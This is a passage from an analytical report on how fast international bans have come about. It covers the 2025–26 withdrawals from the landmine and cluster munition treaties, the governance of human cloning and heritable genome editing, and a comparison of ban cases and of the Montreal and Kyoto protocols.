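- Each has an electronic mechanism to destroy itself and another feature to deactivate it.

The secretariat of the Convention on Cluster Munitions says in *Basic Background Information* (2026) that the ban has "no exceptions", "only exclusions". This is legally correct, because a weapon outside the definition is not a cluster munition, but armies that could afford the excluded weapons kept a way to attack scattered vehicles from a distance. These weapons could do some of what cluster munitions did, though they could not saturate an area cheaply.

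Neither treaty has a standing body of inspectors. Members of the cluster munitions treaty must send the UN Secretary-General a report within 180 days of joining and an update every April. About 95 per cent have filed the first report, but only 60 per cent filed the annual update in 2025. A member that suspects another of a breach can ask for clarification through the Secretary-General. Campaigners do much of the remaining monitoring by publishing yearly reports that name users and producers.

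All 41 members that declared stocks of cluster munitions have now destroyed them, a total of 1.5 million weapons containing 178.5 million submunitions. These figures exclude any stockpile that a government never declared. Use is easier to detect because unexploded submunitions remain on the ground, but investigators cannot always tell from them who fired the weapons. The campaign's researchers could not confirm who used cluster munitions in northern Mali in May 2026.

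Weak verification probably helped the negotiators finish on time, as it had with the laser protocol. It also gave members only limited ways to check what weapons a hostile neighbor held. This hardly mattered to the countries bordering Russia, because Russia had not joined the treaty.

### The withdrawals since 2025

*Cluster Munition Monitor 2025* (Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor, 2025) reports that Lithuania became the first state to leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions when its withdrawal took effect on 6 March 2025. The same month, ministers from Poland and the three Baltic states recommended leaving the Mine Ban Treaty.

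Human Rights Watch's *Landmines Action Needed to Reinforce Ban* (2025) gives the dates on which five governments formally notified the UN that they were withdrawing from the Mine Ban Treaty. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania did so on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August. A withdrawal takes effect after six months, so the Baltic states left on 27 December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland on 20 February 2026.

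All five said that Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine had changed their security. Each borders Russia, which never joined the treaty and has used mines extensively in the war. Ukraine's foreign ministry says this created "an asymmetric advantage for the aggressor". Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to produce mines again.

Ukraine is still a member and cannot leave in the same way, because a country's withdrawal cannot take effect while it is in an armed conflict. In July 2025 Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty until the war ends. The other members replied that December that the treaty does not allow suspension. UN News (2025) reports signs that Ukraine had already used mines in 2024 and 2025, apparently dropping some from drones.

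The rule on withdrawal was meant to stop governments from abandoning the ban just when they were most tempted to use mines. But it also gives a government that fears invasion a reason to leave while it is still at peace. Finland and its neighbours could see from Ukraine's position that if they waited until they were at war, they might be unable to withdraw.

The United States, which is not a party to the treaty, has moved in the same direction. On 2 December 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered a new policy that lets American forces use mines anywhere in the world, reversing limits the Biden administration set in 2022. Handicap International's *Streubomben Monitor 2026* (2026) also reports that in September 2025 Israel signed a three-year contract to make cluster munitions for the United States.

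Casualties have risen too. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that mines and other explosive remnants killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. The five departing states cannot have done most of the new mine-laying behind such figures, because the treaty still bound them for nearly all of that year.

Campaigners suspect that Lithuania's exit from the cluster munitions treaty encouraged the exits from the landmine treaty. The timing fits, but a shared fear of Russia is enough to explain the exits from both. The cluster munitions treaty has lost only one member partly because Estonia, Finland, Latvia and Poland had never joined it.

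The withdrawals suggest that a ban on a useful weapon can last for decades while its members feel safe, but can come under strain when one of them faces an enemy that still has the weapon. The absence of the major powers matters most in that situation. A treaty that bound Russia might have reassured its neighbours, if they believed that Russia would comply, but the Mine Ban Treaty required them to give up mines without a promise from Russia to do the same. Negotiators reached agreement faster in 1997 by leaving that problem unsolved, and the consequences became visible in 2025.

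Five departures out of 166 members are still a small share, and renewed military value does not always outweigh the ban. Norway also borders Russia but has stayed in the treaty. Lebanon had for years cited its security situation as a reason not to join, but it acceded on 1 May 2026, as Human Rights Watch's *Lebanon Joins Mine Ban Treaty* (2026) reports. That brought membership back up to 162, with 35 states outside, according to the treaty's support office (Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention, 2026).

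## Case history: human cloning and heritable genome editing

As of December 2026, no global treaty bans human cloning or heritable genome editing. Yet when governments first banned them, nobody had done either, and no army or industry stood to lose much by giving them up. Poland and Finland, by contrast, left the Mine Ban Treaty to recover a weapon their armies had once relied on.

### What the techniques involve

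Nearly every cell in the body keeps almost all its DNA in a nucleus. To clone a sheep, scientists replace the nucleus of an egg with the nucleus of a body cell from the sheep they want to copy. If the egg starts to divide, it becomes an embryo with nearly the same DNA as that sheep.

In reproductive cloning, a doctor would place a cloned embryo in a woman's womb to produce a child. In research cloning, which supporters usually call therapeutic cloning, scientists grow the embryo in a dish for a few days and then take it apart for its stem cells, which can develop into many kinds of tissue. They hoped to use these cells to grow transplants that a patient's body would not reject. Both kinds begin with the same steps. Langlois (2017), in *The global governance of human cloning*, points out that for people who think human life starts at fertilisation, research cloning is reproductive too.

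Genome editing changes DNA at a chosen place. In the most common method, CRISPR-Cas9, a guide molecule leads an enzyme to a matching stretch of DNA, which the enzyme cuts. The cell's repair of the cut can disable a gene or, if scientists supply a template, rewrite it. Laboratories had adapted the method to human cells by 2013. Doctors already edit the body cells of patients with diseases such as sickle cell. Those changes are not inherited, so a patient can still pass the original mutation to a child, according to KSL's *Gene-edited babies are now closer to becoming a reality*.

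Heritable editing, also called germline editing, can change every cell of the resulting person, including the eggs or sperm that can pass the change on to the next generation. Scientists can also edit an embryo in the laboratory and never implant it, so no child inherits the change. Many countries have separate rules for that research, or no rules at all.

### The year after Dolly

A few countries had acted before the cloning of Dolly the sheep was announced in February 1997. Germany's Embryo Protection Act of 1990 made both human cloning and heritable editing crimes. Other countries moved within weeks of the announcement. In early March President Clinton barred federal money from human cloning, and Argentina prohibited cloning experiments by decree. California passed a five-year moratorium that October. In November the members of UNESCO, the UN's science and culture agency, adopted a nonbinding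 declaration that called reproductive cloning contrary to human dignity.

The Council of Europe could move quickly because it had just finished a relevant treaty and needed only to add a protocol banning human cloning. The Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine, usually called the Oviedo Convention, opened for signature in Oviedo, Spain, on 4 April 1997, six weeks after the news about Dolly. The protocol prohibits any intervention "seeking to create a human being genetically identical to another human being", living or dead, and allows no exceptions. Nineteen states signed it in Paris on 12 January 1998. A Chicago physicist, Richard Seed, had made headlines the week before by announcing that he would clone people.

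The drafters avoided the hardest question by leaving each country to define "human being". The Netherlands declared that it took the term to mean a person who has been born. Governments that wanted to keep research cloning legal could therefore accept the same text as governments that regarded every embryo as a person. This vagueness mattered little in 1997, because research cloning had no obvious use. Scientists first isolated human embryonic stem cells in November 1998, a year after the Council adopted the protocol. That gave research cloning a medical purpose and people ready to defend it.

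The protocol came quickly, but by 2017 only 23 of the Council's 47 members had ratified it, according to Langlois. A state has to accept the Oviedo Convention first, and neither Germany nor the United Kingdom has signed it. Germany thought parts of the convention were too permissive, particularly on medical research with people who cannot consent, while the United Kingdom objected to its ban on creating embryos for research.

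In Britain, a High Court judge ruled on 15 November 2001 that the country's embryo law did not cover embryos made by transferring a nucleus, which seemed to leave reproductive cloning unregulated. Within 19 days, Parliament passed a short act that made it a crime to place such an embryo in a woman but did not ban research cloning. The US House of Representatives voted in 2001 and again in 2003 to ban both reproductive and research cloning. Senators could not agree on whether to include research, and Congress has never passed a ban on either.

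### How the UN treaty failed

In August 2001, France and Germany asked the United Nations to negotiate a worldwide ban on reproductive cloning. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *2003 CGS Report on the UN Cloning Treaty Negotiations* (2003), they deliberately left out research cloning because they thought a ban that included it could never win the broad agreement a UN treaty needs. Germany proposed this narrower ban even though its own law also forbade research cloning.

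The General Assembly set up a committee in December 2001. When delegates first met, in February 2002, they generally agreed that nobody should clone babies. Christian Much, the head of the German delegation, called research cloning "the real fundamental issue", as the Center for Genetics and Society's *Cloning* (2002) records.

By the autumn of 2003 there were two rival proposals. Costa Rica had drafted a convention against all human cloning, and 45 countries, including the United States, Italy and Spain, sponsored a similar resolution. Fourteen others, including Belgium, Britain, China and Japan, backed a ban on reproductive cloning only. Under the Belgian version, each country could choose to ban, suspend or strictly regulate research cloning.

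Opponents of research cloning preferred no treaty to one that banned only reproductive cloning. Langlois explains that they feared such a treaty would implicitly endorse research cloning. The United Nations' *General Assembly Decides to Include Item on Reproductive Cloning in Its Agenda* reports that Britain told the Assembly it would never join a convention that banned research cloning. The two camps had different first choices, but the second choice of both was no treaty. Negotiators on CFCs could settle on a figure between a freeze and a 95 per cent cut, but there was no obvious halfway point on whether an embryo in a dish deserves protection.

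The United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning*, the official record of the talks, gives the votes.

| Date | Question | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 November 2003 | Postpone the subject for two years (legal committee) | 80 | 79 | 15 |
| 18 February 2005 | Recommend a declaration (legal committee) | 71 | 35 | 43 |
| 8 March 2005 | Adopt the declaration (General Assembly) | 84 | 34 | 37 |

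Iran proposed the postponement on behalf of the Organization of the Islamic Conference, and most supporters of the narrow ban voted for it, apparently to keep a total ban from passing. The Assembly shortened the delay to one year. In November 2004 the legal committee decided to write a declaration instead of a treaty.

In March 2005, the UN General Assembly adopted a declaration asking states to outlaw human cloning in all its forms "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity". A government can read that as condemning all cloning or only the kinds it considers incompatible with human dignity. The declaration is not binding, and several delegates immediately said it would change nothing in their countries.

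The final vote is a poor guide to what governments thought about cloning babies. China, India, Belgium, Spain, Canada and France all voted against the declaration, but according to the United Nations press release (2005), they all said afterwards that they opposed reproductive cloning or already forbade it. Norway had outlawed research cloning too, and voted no only because the text lacked consensus. Singapore's delegate said that states still unanimously agreed that reproductive cloning should be banned, and complained that the original initiative had been "hijacked". France and Germany had begun the process together, but Germany voted for the declaration and France against it. Spain had sponsored the total ban in 2003, but its government changed the next year and it voted no in 2005.

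UN procedure did not let a single country veto a cloning ban, and a majority could probably have pushed through a total ban at some point. But Britain, China and Japan would have stayed out, and the ban would have bound mainly countries that had no wish to do such research. Supporters of the narrow ban could have written a treaty among themselves, as Canada and other willing governments had done for landmines, but nobody tried. The most likely reason is that these governments already had laws against reproductive cloning, or could pass them without help, so a treaty would have gained them little.

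### A second attempt at UNESCO

UNESCO took up the question again in 2008. It has one bioethics committee of independent experts and another of government representatives, and Langlois, who sat in on several meetings, describes how the two failed to make progress. The experts' working group recommended a binding convention that year, withdrew the idea in 2009 after governments showed little enthusiasm, and recommended it again in 2010, which puzzled American delegates. One expert asked Germany and Brazil why they considered a treaty premature in 2010 when they had thought it timely in 2001. By 2011 the experts disagreed among themselves, and because they worked by consensus, they dropped the matter.

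This episode is useful evidence about substitutes because research cloning had gained one in the meantime. In 2007 scientists in Japan and the United States reprogrammed ordinary human skin cells into induced pluripotent stem (iPS) cells, which behave much like stem cells from an embryo but can be made without eggs or embryos. That November Ian Wilmut, who had led the team that cloned Dolly, said he would give up research cloning in favour of the new method.

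Research cloning had not yet delivered anything. In 2004, during the UN talks, a South Korean team claimed to have taken stem cells from a cloned human embryo, but investigators later found that it had fabricated the results. Scientists first obtained such cells in 2013. A good substitute was not enough to produce a treaty, since the talks stalled after 2007 even though countries would have lost much less by accepting a total ban. The outgoing chair of the expert committee thought consensus would always be impossible because the dispute was fundamentally a philosophical one about the status of the embryo. A substitute does not settle that kind of disagreement. Attention had also faded by then, so few governments had a reason to reopen an argument they remembered as bitter.

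In 2015 the experts again called for a binding ban on reproductive cloning, and this time the government representatives found the recommendation "pertinent and timely". UNESCO still did not start drafting a ban. Langlois suggests that the research success of 2013 may have made cloned babies seem less like science fiction, but admits this is speculation.

### A rule older than the technique

Heritable editing has the opposite history. The rule came early, and the means of breaking it came much later.

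Article 13 of the Oviedo Convention allows changes to a person's genome only to prevent, diagnose or treat disease, and only if the aim is not to alter the genome of any descendant. Because the test is intention, a doctor whose cancer treatment damages a patient's sperm does not breach it, just as a soldier who accidentally blinds someone with a rangefinder does not breach the laser protocol. When the Council of Europe adopted the article in 1996, gene therapy was a few years old and nobody could alter an embryo's DNA with any precision. The ban meant giving up little, and no group of researchers or patients was asking for permission. The Council's bioethics committee re-examined the article in 2022 and left it unchanged.

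National rules followed a similar pattern. *International regulatory landscape and integration of corrective genome editing* describes a survey of 14 countries that one would expect to be relatively permissive, since they allowed research on embryonic stem cells. Thirteen prohibited heritable modification. The exception was the United States, where regulators controlled clinical trials and restricted funding.

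CRISPR shifted the focus of these rules from cloning to genome editing. In March 2015, as rumours spread that scientists had edited human embryos, two groups of researchers published warnings, and one group asked colleagues to stop all such work. The first paper reporting edited human embryos appeared the next month, from a team at Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou. The team had tried to repair the gene behind a serious blood disorder, using embryos that could not develop into babies. They injected 86 embryos, and of the 54 survivors they tested, only a handful carried the intended repair. Many had cuts in the wrong places. Croydon records in *Debate Before Decree* that *Nature* and *Science* had both rejected the paper before *Protein and Cell*, a little-known journal, accepted it.

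The United States then acted indirectly within eight months. In December 2015, with almost no debate, Congress added a clause to a spending bill that stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering any application to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. A trial without the agency's approval would be illegal, so the clause amounts to a moratorium. It expires with each budget, but Congress has kept renewing it.

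Scientists, meanwhile, were becoming more open to heritable editing. *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?* reviews the statements that professional and ethical bodies had issued by 2018, most of which opposed heritable editing for the time being. But a committee of the American national academies had tentatively supported it in 2017, for serious diseases and under strict conditions. Many other statements opposed it on safety grounds, an objection that weakens as the technique improves.

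### He Jiankui

In November 2018, just before an international summit on genome editing in Hong Kong, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. The girls' father had HIV, and He Jiankui had tried to make them resistant to infection by disabling CCR5, a gene for a protein that the virus uses to enter cells. A third edited child was born the following year.

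Few scientists defended He Jiankui. The edits did not match the natural mutation known to give resistance to HIV, and nobody could be sure what other effects they had. The experiment also met no real medical need, because clinics could already keep an infected father from passing on the virus by washing his sperm, which He's team also did.

He Jiankui's work violated the rules of China's health and science ministries (Vermeer, 2024, *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*), and other researchers had known about it without stopping it. Those rules carried no criminal penalty of their own, but a Shenzhen court convicted him in December 2019 of practising medicine illegally and sentenced him to three years in prison.

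China then made it a specific crime to implant an edited or cloned human embryo in a person or an animal, with up to seven years in prison in the worst cases. Legislators passed the amendment to the criminal code in December 2020, 25 months after He's announcement, and it took effect the following March. The scandal over genome editing thus led China to ban reproductive cloning by criminal law as well, 23 years after Dolly.

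Japan had the same warning but took much longer to legislate. Its government's bioethics panel called in 2019 for discussion of a law. Jiji Press' *Japan Eyes Ban on Gene-Edited Babies* (2025) reports that the country did not legislate then because nobody there had used gene editing clinically. It reconsidered a law as researchers came closer to making eggs and sperm from stem cells, and parliament passed one on 17 July 2026. Tuoi Tre News' *Japan enacts bill to regulate gene-edited 'designer babies'* (2026) reports that anyone who implants an edited embryo in a human or animal womb faces up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to 10 million yen, or both. The law also covers embryos made from stem-cell eggs and sperm. Scientists may still edit embryos for basic research, but they must submit their plans and wait 60 days, and the government can order changes or stop the work.

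Japan kept research legal and banned only implantation, as Britain had with cloning in 2001. China's criminal clause also covers only implantation. Legislators can pass such a ban without agreeing on the status of an embryo in a dish, and national parliaments seem to find this kind of ban easier to agree on than the United Nations did.

### The argument over a moratorium

In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries called in *Nature* for a global moratorium on clinical uses of heritable genome editing. They included Emmanuelle Charpentier, a co-inventor of CRISPR editing, and Eric Lander, a leader of the Human Genome Project. They asked every country to promise not to allow any such use for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could go ahead if it gave public notice, consulted others for a couple of years, and concluded after open debate that its citizens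 broadly supported the use. Laboratory research on embryos would continue.

"Adopt a moratorium on heritable genome editing" (Nature, 2019) proposed voluntary promises that each government could withdraw, rather than a treaty. Under the usual legal distinction, this would have been closer to a coordinated set of declarations than to a ban.

Other scientists objected even to that. Jennifer Doudna, who shared the invention with Charpentier, did not sign. Vermeer reports that many leading researchers agreed that the problems needed attention but thought the call for a moratorium unnecessary and unhelpful. Part of the disagreement went back to the Hong Kong summit. Its organisers condemned He's experiment and judged the risks too great for clinical trials, but they said in the same statement that it was time to define a "responsible translational pathway toward such trials" (quoted in *Regulatory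 framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*). People who wanted a pathway worried that a moratorium would be hard to lift, while supporters of a moratorium thought that planning a pathway took for granted that the trials should eventually go ahead.

The heads of the American academies of science and medicine and of Britain's Royal Society replied by setting up an international commission. In 2020 the commission said that nobody should start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until scientists could make precise changes reliably, and then described which uses might come first. Vermeer notes that this could be mistaken for a moratorium, although the commission did not recommend one. It set a technical condition that laboratories might one day meet.

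The World Health Organization's own framework, published in July 2021, also did not recommend a moratorium. It proposed clinical trial registries, national oversight, international cooperation and a confidential way to report misconduct, which might have helped the people who knew about He's plans. WHO was supposed to review progress after three years, but *Navigating the human gene editing scene and proposing a new governance framework* reports that no review had appeared by the end of 2025.

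In May 2025, the International Society for Cell and Gene Therapy, the American Society of Gene and Cell Therapy and the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine went further, calling for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable editing. The Alliance represents companies that make treatments that edit patients' body cells. These companies do not sell heritable editing, and they supported a moratorium partly to protect their own business, since a scandal over edited babies could turn the public against gene editing in general.

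### Counting the national bans

Françoise Baylis, a Canadian philosopher, and three colleagues published the fullest survey of national rules in 2020. They found relevant documents in 96 of the 106 countries they examined.

| Use of an edited embryo | Countries that prohibit it | Countries that expressly permit it | Unclear or silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory research only | 23 | 11 | 62 |
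| Starting a pregnancy | 75, five of them with exceptions | 0 | 21 |

Nearly all the countries that had addressed using an edited embryo to produce a child prohibited it, while those with rules on research disagreed about whether to allow it. This contrast between the rows resembles the division at the UN over cloning.

The figure of 75 is less impressive than it sounds, because the survey left out almost half of the UN's 193 members, and those states are probably less likely to have rules. The documents surveyed also varied in force. *Recent Developments in the Regulation of Heritable Human Genome Editing* notes that they included guidelines and codes of conduct as well as legislation. It adds that many of the relevant laws predate gene editing and do not mention it, so a court would have to decide whether those laws apply. He Jiankui's case shows that a prohibition without a matching penalty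 can fail to stop a determined scientist. However, the survey predates new laws in China and Japan that replaced weak rules with criminal prohibitions.

### Who would want it?

Governments could ban these techniques quickly because hardly anyone wanted to use them. Couples who cannot conceive can use donated eggs or sperm, or adopt. Cloning would offer them a child genetically linked to one parent, but at a high risk. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 reconstructed eggs. Langlois finds that people on both sides of the ethical debate mostly agree that attempting to clone humans would be too dangerous for mother and child.

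Heritable editing has a more serious medical purpose than cloning, but most couples who might use it could screen embryos instead. A clinic creates several embryos by IVF, tests a few cells from each, and transfers one without the disease. If both parents carry one copy of a mutation that causes illness only in people with two copies, each embryo has a one in four chance of being affected. With five embryos, the chance that all are affected is (1/4)⁵, about one in a thousand. If one parent has a disease that a single copy causes, each embryo's risk is usually one in two, and the chance that all five are affected is (1/2)⁵, about 3 per cent. Screening fails more often when a couple produces only one or two embryos.

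Embryo screening cannot help when every embryo will have the disease, for example when both parents have cystic fibrosis. There are few such couples, and the 2020 commission gave them first priority for editing. Screening is also no substitute for people who want to change traits that depend on hundreds of genes, or to give a child a resistance that neither parent has. Alarm about "designer babies" is about these uses. Screening therefore meets most of the medical demand for editing, and the public finds the remaining uses hardest to accept.

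Commercial interest in heritable editing is growing. News reports collected in mid-2026 by the Center for Genetics and Society, an American group critical of heritable editing, describe a start-up called Preventive that hopes to edit embryos to prevent disease, and researchers at Columbia University who had edited early human embryos with unprecedented accuracy. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"*, reports other scientists' unease about editing single-cell embryos. Another company, Origin Genomics in New York, wants to prove that the benefits of correcting disease genes in embryos outweigh the risks, according to Stein (2026), in *Making gene-edited babies is illegal*. These firms are small and sell nothing yet, but they already give legislators who want stricter rules on editing an opponent that was absent in 1997,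 when no company's future depended on keeping cloning legal.

### Small laboratories and loud alarms

The bans on human cloning and heritable genome editing show that a ban can be fast even when production isn't concentrated. There are thousands of fertility clinics, and many own the equipment a small team would need to edit an embryo. No company could settle the matter by changing its position, as DuPont could, but governments didn't need such a company's consent either. The people best placed to break the rules were mostly doctors and university scientists, who depend on licences and public grants, so national governments have strong leverage over them.

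Outsiders would find a breach hard to detect. A DNA test can show that a child is a clone if someone knows which child to test and can get a sample from the person who was cloned. In December 2002 Clonaid, a company linked to a religious sect, announced the birth of a cloned girl but never let anyone test her, and almost nobody now believes the claim. An edited gene may be even harder to recognise, because a change of one or two DNA letters can look like a natural mutation. The public learned about He Jiankui's gene-edited twins because a journalist found his trial documents and he wanted recognition. A scientist who preferred secrecy might have gone unnoticed for years.

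Governments banned human cloning and heritable genome editing with little discussion of inspections because, as with blinding lasers, they had little to fear from other countries cheating. If a clinic abroad secretly clones someone, the child may suffer, but no other country becomes poorer or less safe. Verification matters less when a state has no reason to drop its own ban if others break theirs.

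Both technologies drew intense public attention from the start, and nearly all of the attention to cloning was hostile. Gallup found in 2001 that 88 per cent of Americans thought cloning humans morally wrong. Opponents could also draw on older fears of eugenics and of the mass-produced people in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, the kind of grafting Price describes. Opinion on heritable editing is less uniform. When the Pew Research Center asked Americans in 2018 about changing a baby's genes, 72 per cent thought it appropriate for treating a serious disease present at birth, while 80 per cent thought that raising intelligence would take the technology too far. Such divided opinion gives legislators a reason to regulate editing but not necessarily to forbid it.

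The alarm after Dolly, and again after He Jiankui, led mostly to national laws. Governments that already agreed with their own public could legislate in a year or two. At the United Nations, the same alarm led countries to negotiate, which then gave opponents of research cloning a chance to seek a broader ban.

### Do national bans make a treaty unnecessary?

The American delegation at UNESCO thought that the organisation should help countries write their own laws rather than pursue a treaty. There is a good case for this. A country that bans cloning gets nearly all the benefit whatever its neighbours do, so in Barrett's terms there is no free riding for a treaty to prevent. Criminal law also reaches individual doctors, whereas a treaty binds only governments, which must then pass such laws anyway. And after almost thirty years without a global rule, there is still no confirmed case of a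 cloned human being in any country, though the danger and the lack of demand might have prevented it even without national bans.

People may travel abroad to avoid a ban at home. *Heritable Genome Editing in a Global Context* (Rosemann, Balen and colleagues, 2019) describes national rules that vary because of real differences in values, and a concern that clinics might exploit the gaps. Fertility doctors have already gone abroad to avoid restrictions. In 2015 a team from New York went to Mexico to transfer an embryo made with DNA from three people, which American rules did not allow. The team's leader later said that there were no rules in Mexico. In 2019 a Russian biologist, Denis Rebrikov, announced a plan to implant edited embryos, at a time when Russian law on the point was unclear. The health ministry called the idea premature, and he did not go ahead. The *Wall Street Journal* reported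 in November 2025 that Preventive had considered working in the United Arab Emirates, although the company says it will not attempt a pregnancy until research shows that editing is safe.

A country can try to deal with travel on its own. French law, for example, punishes residents who go abroad and supply their cells for cloning. But few countries go that far, and prosecutors seem unlikely to take a child's parents to court often.

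National rules can also loosen. South Africa's 2024 research ethics guidelines set out conditions under which scientists might carry out heritable editing, though lawyers disagree about whether an older statute still forbids it. A treaty would make such a change harder because a government would first have to withdraw publicly. It would also give countries without rules a text to copy, which some developing countries told UNESCO they wanted.

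A treaty would not have stopped He Jiankui unless it had obliged China to add criminal penalties to its existing rules, which China did on its own two years later. A treaty might matter more to a start-up choosing where to open a clinic, but it would have to include the few countries willing to host one, and those countries are the least likely to join.

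## The six cases compared factor by factor

The Council of Europe adopted its ban on human cloning in under nine months, although thousands of clinics might have attempted cloning and outsiders would have struggled to detect it. A fast ban therefore doesn't require either concentrated production or easy verification. Either might still speed up a ban, and the best way to find out is to compare cases that differ mainly on one factor.

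The table below scores the cases on the original four factors and on three more: how much the holders valued the technology, how clear a line the ban drew, and how the forum took decisions. Cluster munitions and cloning have two rows each, because negotiators failed once and succeeded once with both. The scores describe the position when the talks in that row began, and follow these rules:

- Substitute: high if users already had something that did most of the same job, medium if it did part of the job or was not yet on sale, low if they had nothing.
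- Concentration: high if a handful of firms or countries did nearly all the production or development, low if dozens could.
- Verifiability: high if outsiders could detect most breaches, medium if they could detect use but not production or storage, low if a breach could easily stay secret.
- Salience: high if the subject was prominent in the general news, medium if it drew occasional coverage and specialist campaigns, low if it drew hardly any.
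- Value: high if the holders used the technology routinely, medium if they were developing it for a purpose they cared about, low if almost nobody had a use for it.
- Clarity: high if an inspector could identify a banned item by examining it, medium if that depended on its purpose or on fine technical detail, low if negotiators disagreed about what to ban.

| Case | Substitute | Concentration | Verifiability | Salience | Value | Clarity | Forum rule | Result |
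|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs, 1986–87 | Medium | High | High | High | High | High | Ordinary treaty conference | Ban about 4 years after first proposal |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | High | High | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Consensus | Ban after 14 months |
| Landmines, 1996–97 | Medium | Low | Medium | High | High | High | Two-thirds vote among committed states | Ban after 23 years |
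| Cluster munitions, 1974–80 | Medium | Unclear | Medium | Low | High | Medium | Consensus | No ban |
| Cluster munitions, 2007–08 | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | Two-thirds vote among committed states | Ban after 34 years |
| Cloning, Council of Europe, 1997 | Medium | Low | Low | High | Low | Medium | Regional body, states opt in | Ban in under 9 months |
| Cloning, United Nations, 2001–05 | Low | Low | Low | High | Medium | Low | Majority vote | No treaty |
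| Heritable editing, Council of Europe, 1992–96 | High | Low | Low | Low | Low | Medium | Regional body, states opt in | Ban after about 5 years |

Several scores are debatable. Blinding lasers score high on concentration because only the United States and China were known to be close to selling or buying a portable one, but Rosert and Sauer note that armed forces in roughly thirty countries had taken an interest in lasers. CFCs score medium on substitutes because the score averages spray cans, which had cheap alternatives on sale, and refrigerators, which did not.

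### What a ban would cost

How much people lose by giving up a technology depends on its value and on how much of that value a substitute can replace. They lost little in all four cases where a ban came within about five years of the first proposal. Hardly anyone wanted to clone a person or alter a future child's genes, and armies that gave up blinding lasers could keep dazzlers. CFCs fit this pattern least well, since industry used them widely and needed years to bring some of the replacements to market, but even a much more expensive refrigerant would hardly have changed the price of a refrigerator. Bans on landmines and cluster munitions, which armies used routinely, took decades.

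The CCW conference in Vienna in 1995 comes close to a controlled comparison. The same governments discussed blinding lasers and landmines in the same weeks under the same consensus rule. Mines had far more victims and a much larger campaign against them, and most of the talks were about tightening limits on mines, which is easier to agree on than a ban. Yet the conference banned blinding lasers and deadlocked on mines. The obvious difference is that armies relied on mines but had not yet fielded blinding lasers.

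States did not always agree to a ban, even when they had little to lose from it. A good substitute for research cloning appeared in 2007, but UNESCO's talks still produced no agreement. Some states gave up valuable weapons under the landmine and cluster munitions treaties, but those that valued the weapons most did not join.

### Montreal and Kyoto

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 offers a test outside the six cases. It required industrial countries to cut their combined greenhouse gas emissions to 5 per cent below the 1990 level by 2008–2012. It limited emissions rather than banning them, but Sunstein compares it with the Montreal Protocol because the two addressed very similar problems. In both, long-lived gases from many countries damaged the atmosphere, rich countries had emitted most of them, and no country could solve the problem alone.

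| | Montreal Protocol | Kyoto Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost to the United States | $21 billion | $325 billion, or between $91 billion and $852 billion depending on trade in emission permits |
| US Senate vote during the talks | 80–2 for strong action | 95–0 against any treaty that harmed the economy or exempted developing countries |
| Developing countries | Same cuts, ten years later | No cuts |
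| Trade penalties | Yes | No |
| Time from adoption to entry into force | 15 months | About 7 years |

The Kyoto cost estimates come from the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer. Sunstein argues that the United States led on one treaty and rejected the other because it expected to gain from the first and lose from the second. Many countries that accepted Kyoto gave up little. Russia promised to keep its emissions at their 1990 level when they had already fallen 30 per cent below it. Germany promised a cut of 8 per cent, but the collapse of East German industry had already cut its emissions by 10 per cent.

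Sunstein also thinks the harm from ozone loss was easier to picture than the harm from climate change. People could imagine skin cancer, and could respond by giving up spray cans. He thinks the danger from climate change was less vivid and the response more burdensome. The effects of vividness and ease are hard to separate in this comparison, since people can act on their alarm more readily when the response is easy.

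Magraw disputed Sunstein's explanation in *The Worst of Times, or "It Wouldn't Be Cool"* (2008). An environmental lawyer who had been a US government official from 1992 to 2001, he recalled that no generally accepted cost-benefit analysis had guided policy on Kyoto. He blamed a Congress opposed to regulation, a Bush administration with strong ties to the oil industry and little liking for international law, and a Senate reluctant to approve any environmental treaty. Neither Clinton nor Bush ever submitted Kyoto to the Senate for a vote. The paper's title comes from a White House ceremony in 2001, where one of Magraw's staff asked President Bush why he would not sign the protocol and, according to three people present, Bush answered that it wouldn't be cool.

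Magraw adds that the effects of climate change were too uncertain for such calculations to mean much. The estimates Sunstein quotes vary widely. A Clinton administration analysis estimated that Kyoto would add $70 to $110 a year to the average family's energy bill, while an industry-funded study predicted an annual cost of $2,700 per household. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, but a range this wide meant politicians could choose the number that suited a position they already held.

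This weakens Sunstein's account of how Washington reached its decision more than it weakens the contrast between the treaties. Magraw himself says that a much broader set of activities causes climate change, and that this made policy harder. A rule that affects most of the economy will meet more opposition than one that affects a few chemicals, whether or not anyone calculates the costs correctly.

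Kyoto was slow by some measures, but governments adopted it within three years of agreeing in Berlin in 1995 to set emission limits. The expected cost had more effect on which countries joined and how long the treaty took to enter into force than on the speed of adoption.

### When having few producers helps

Of the six technologies, only CFCs and blinding lasers had concentrated production, and both bans came fairly quickly. But concentration also gave Britain's ICI the influence to resist, so the number of producers may matter less than what the leading ones expect to gain.

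Methyl bromide allows a closer test because the Montreal Protocol covers it too. Farmers use this gas to sterilise soil before planting, mainly for strawberries and tomatoes. *A critical review of the successful CFC phase-out* (Gareau, 2010) lists five main producers, in the United States, France and Israel, so the industry was about as concentrated as the CFC industry. The benefits of a phase-out were also large. By one estimate cited in the paper, each 10 per cent cut in methyl bromide emissions could do as much for the ozone layer as bringing the CFC phase-out forward by up to three years.

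Unlike DuPont, the makers of methyl bromide had no replacement to sell. They sat on the treaty's technical committee for the gas, and many of them fought for the committee to report that no alternatives existed. The people running the treaty's assessments had kept CFC producers out in 1989 because they feared similar obstruction, but the producers did not obstruct the work when they were later let in.

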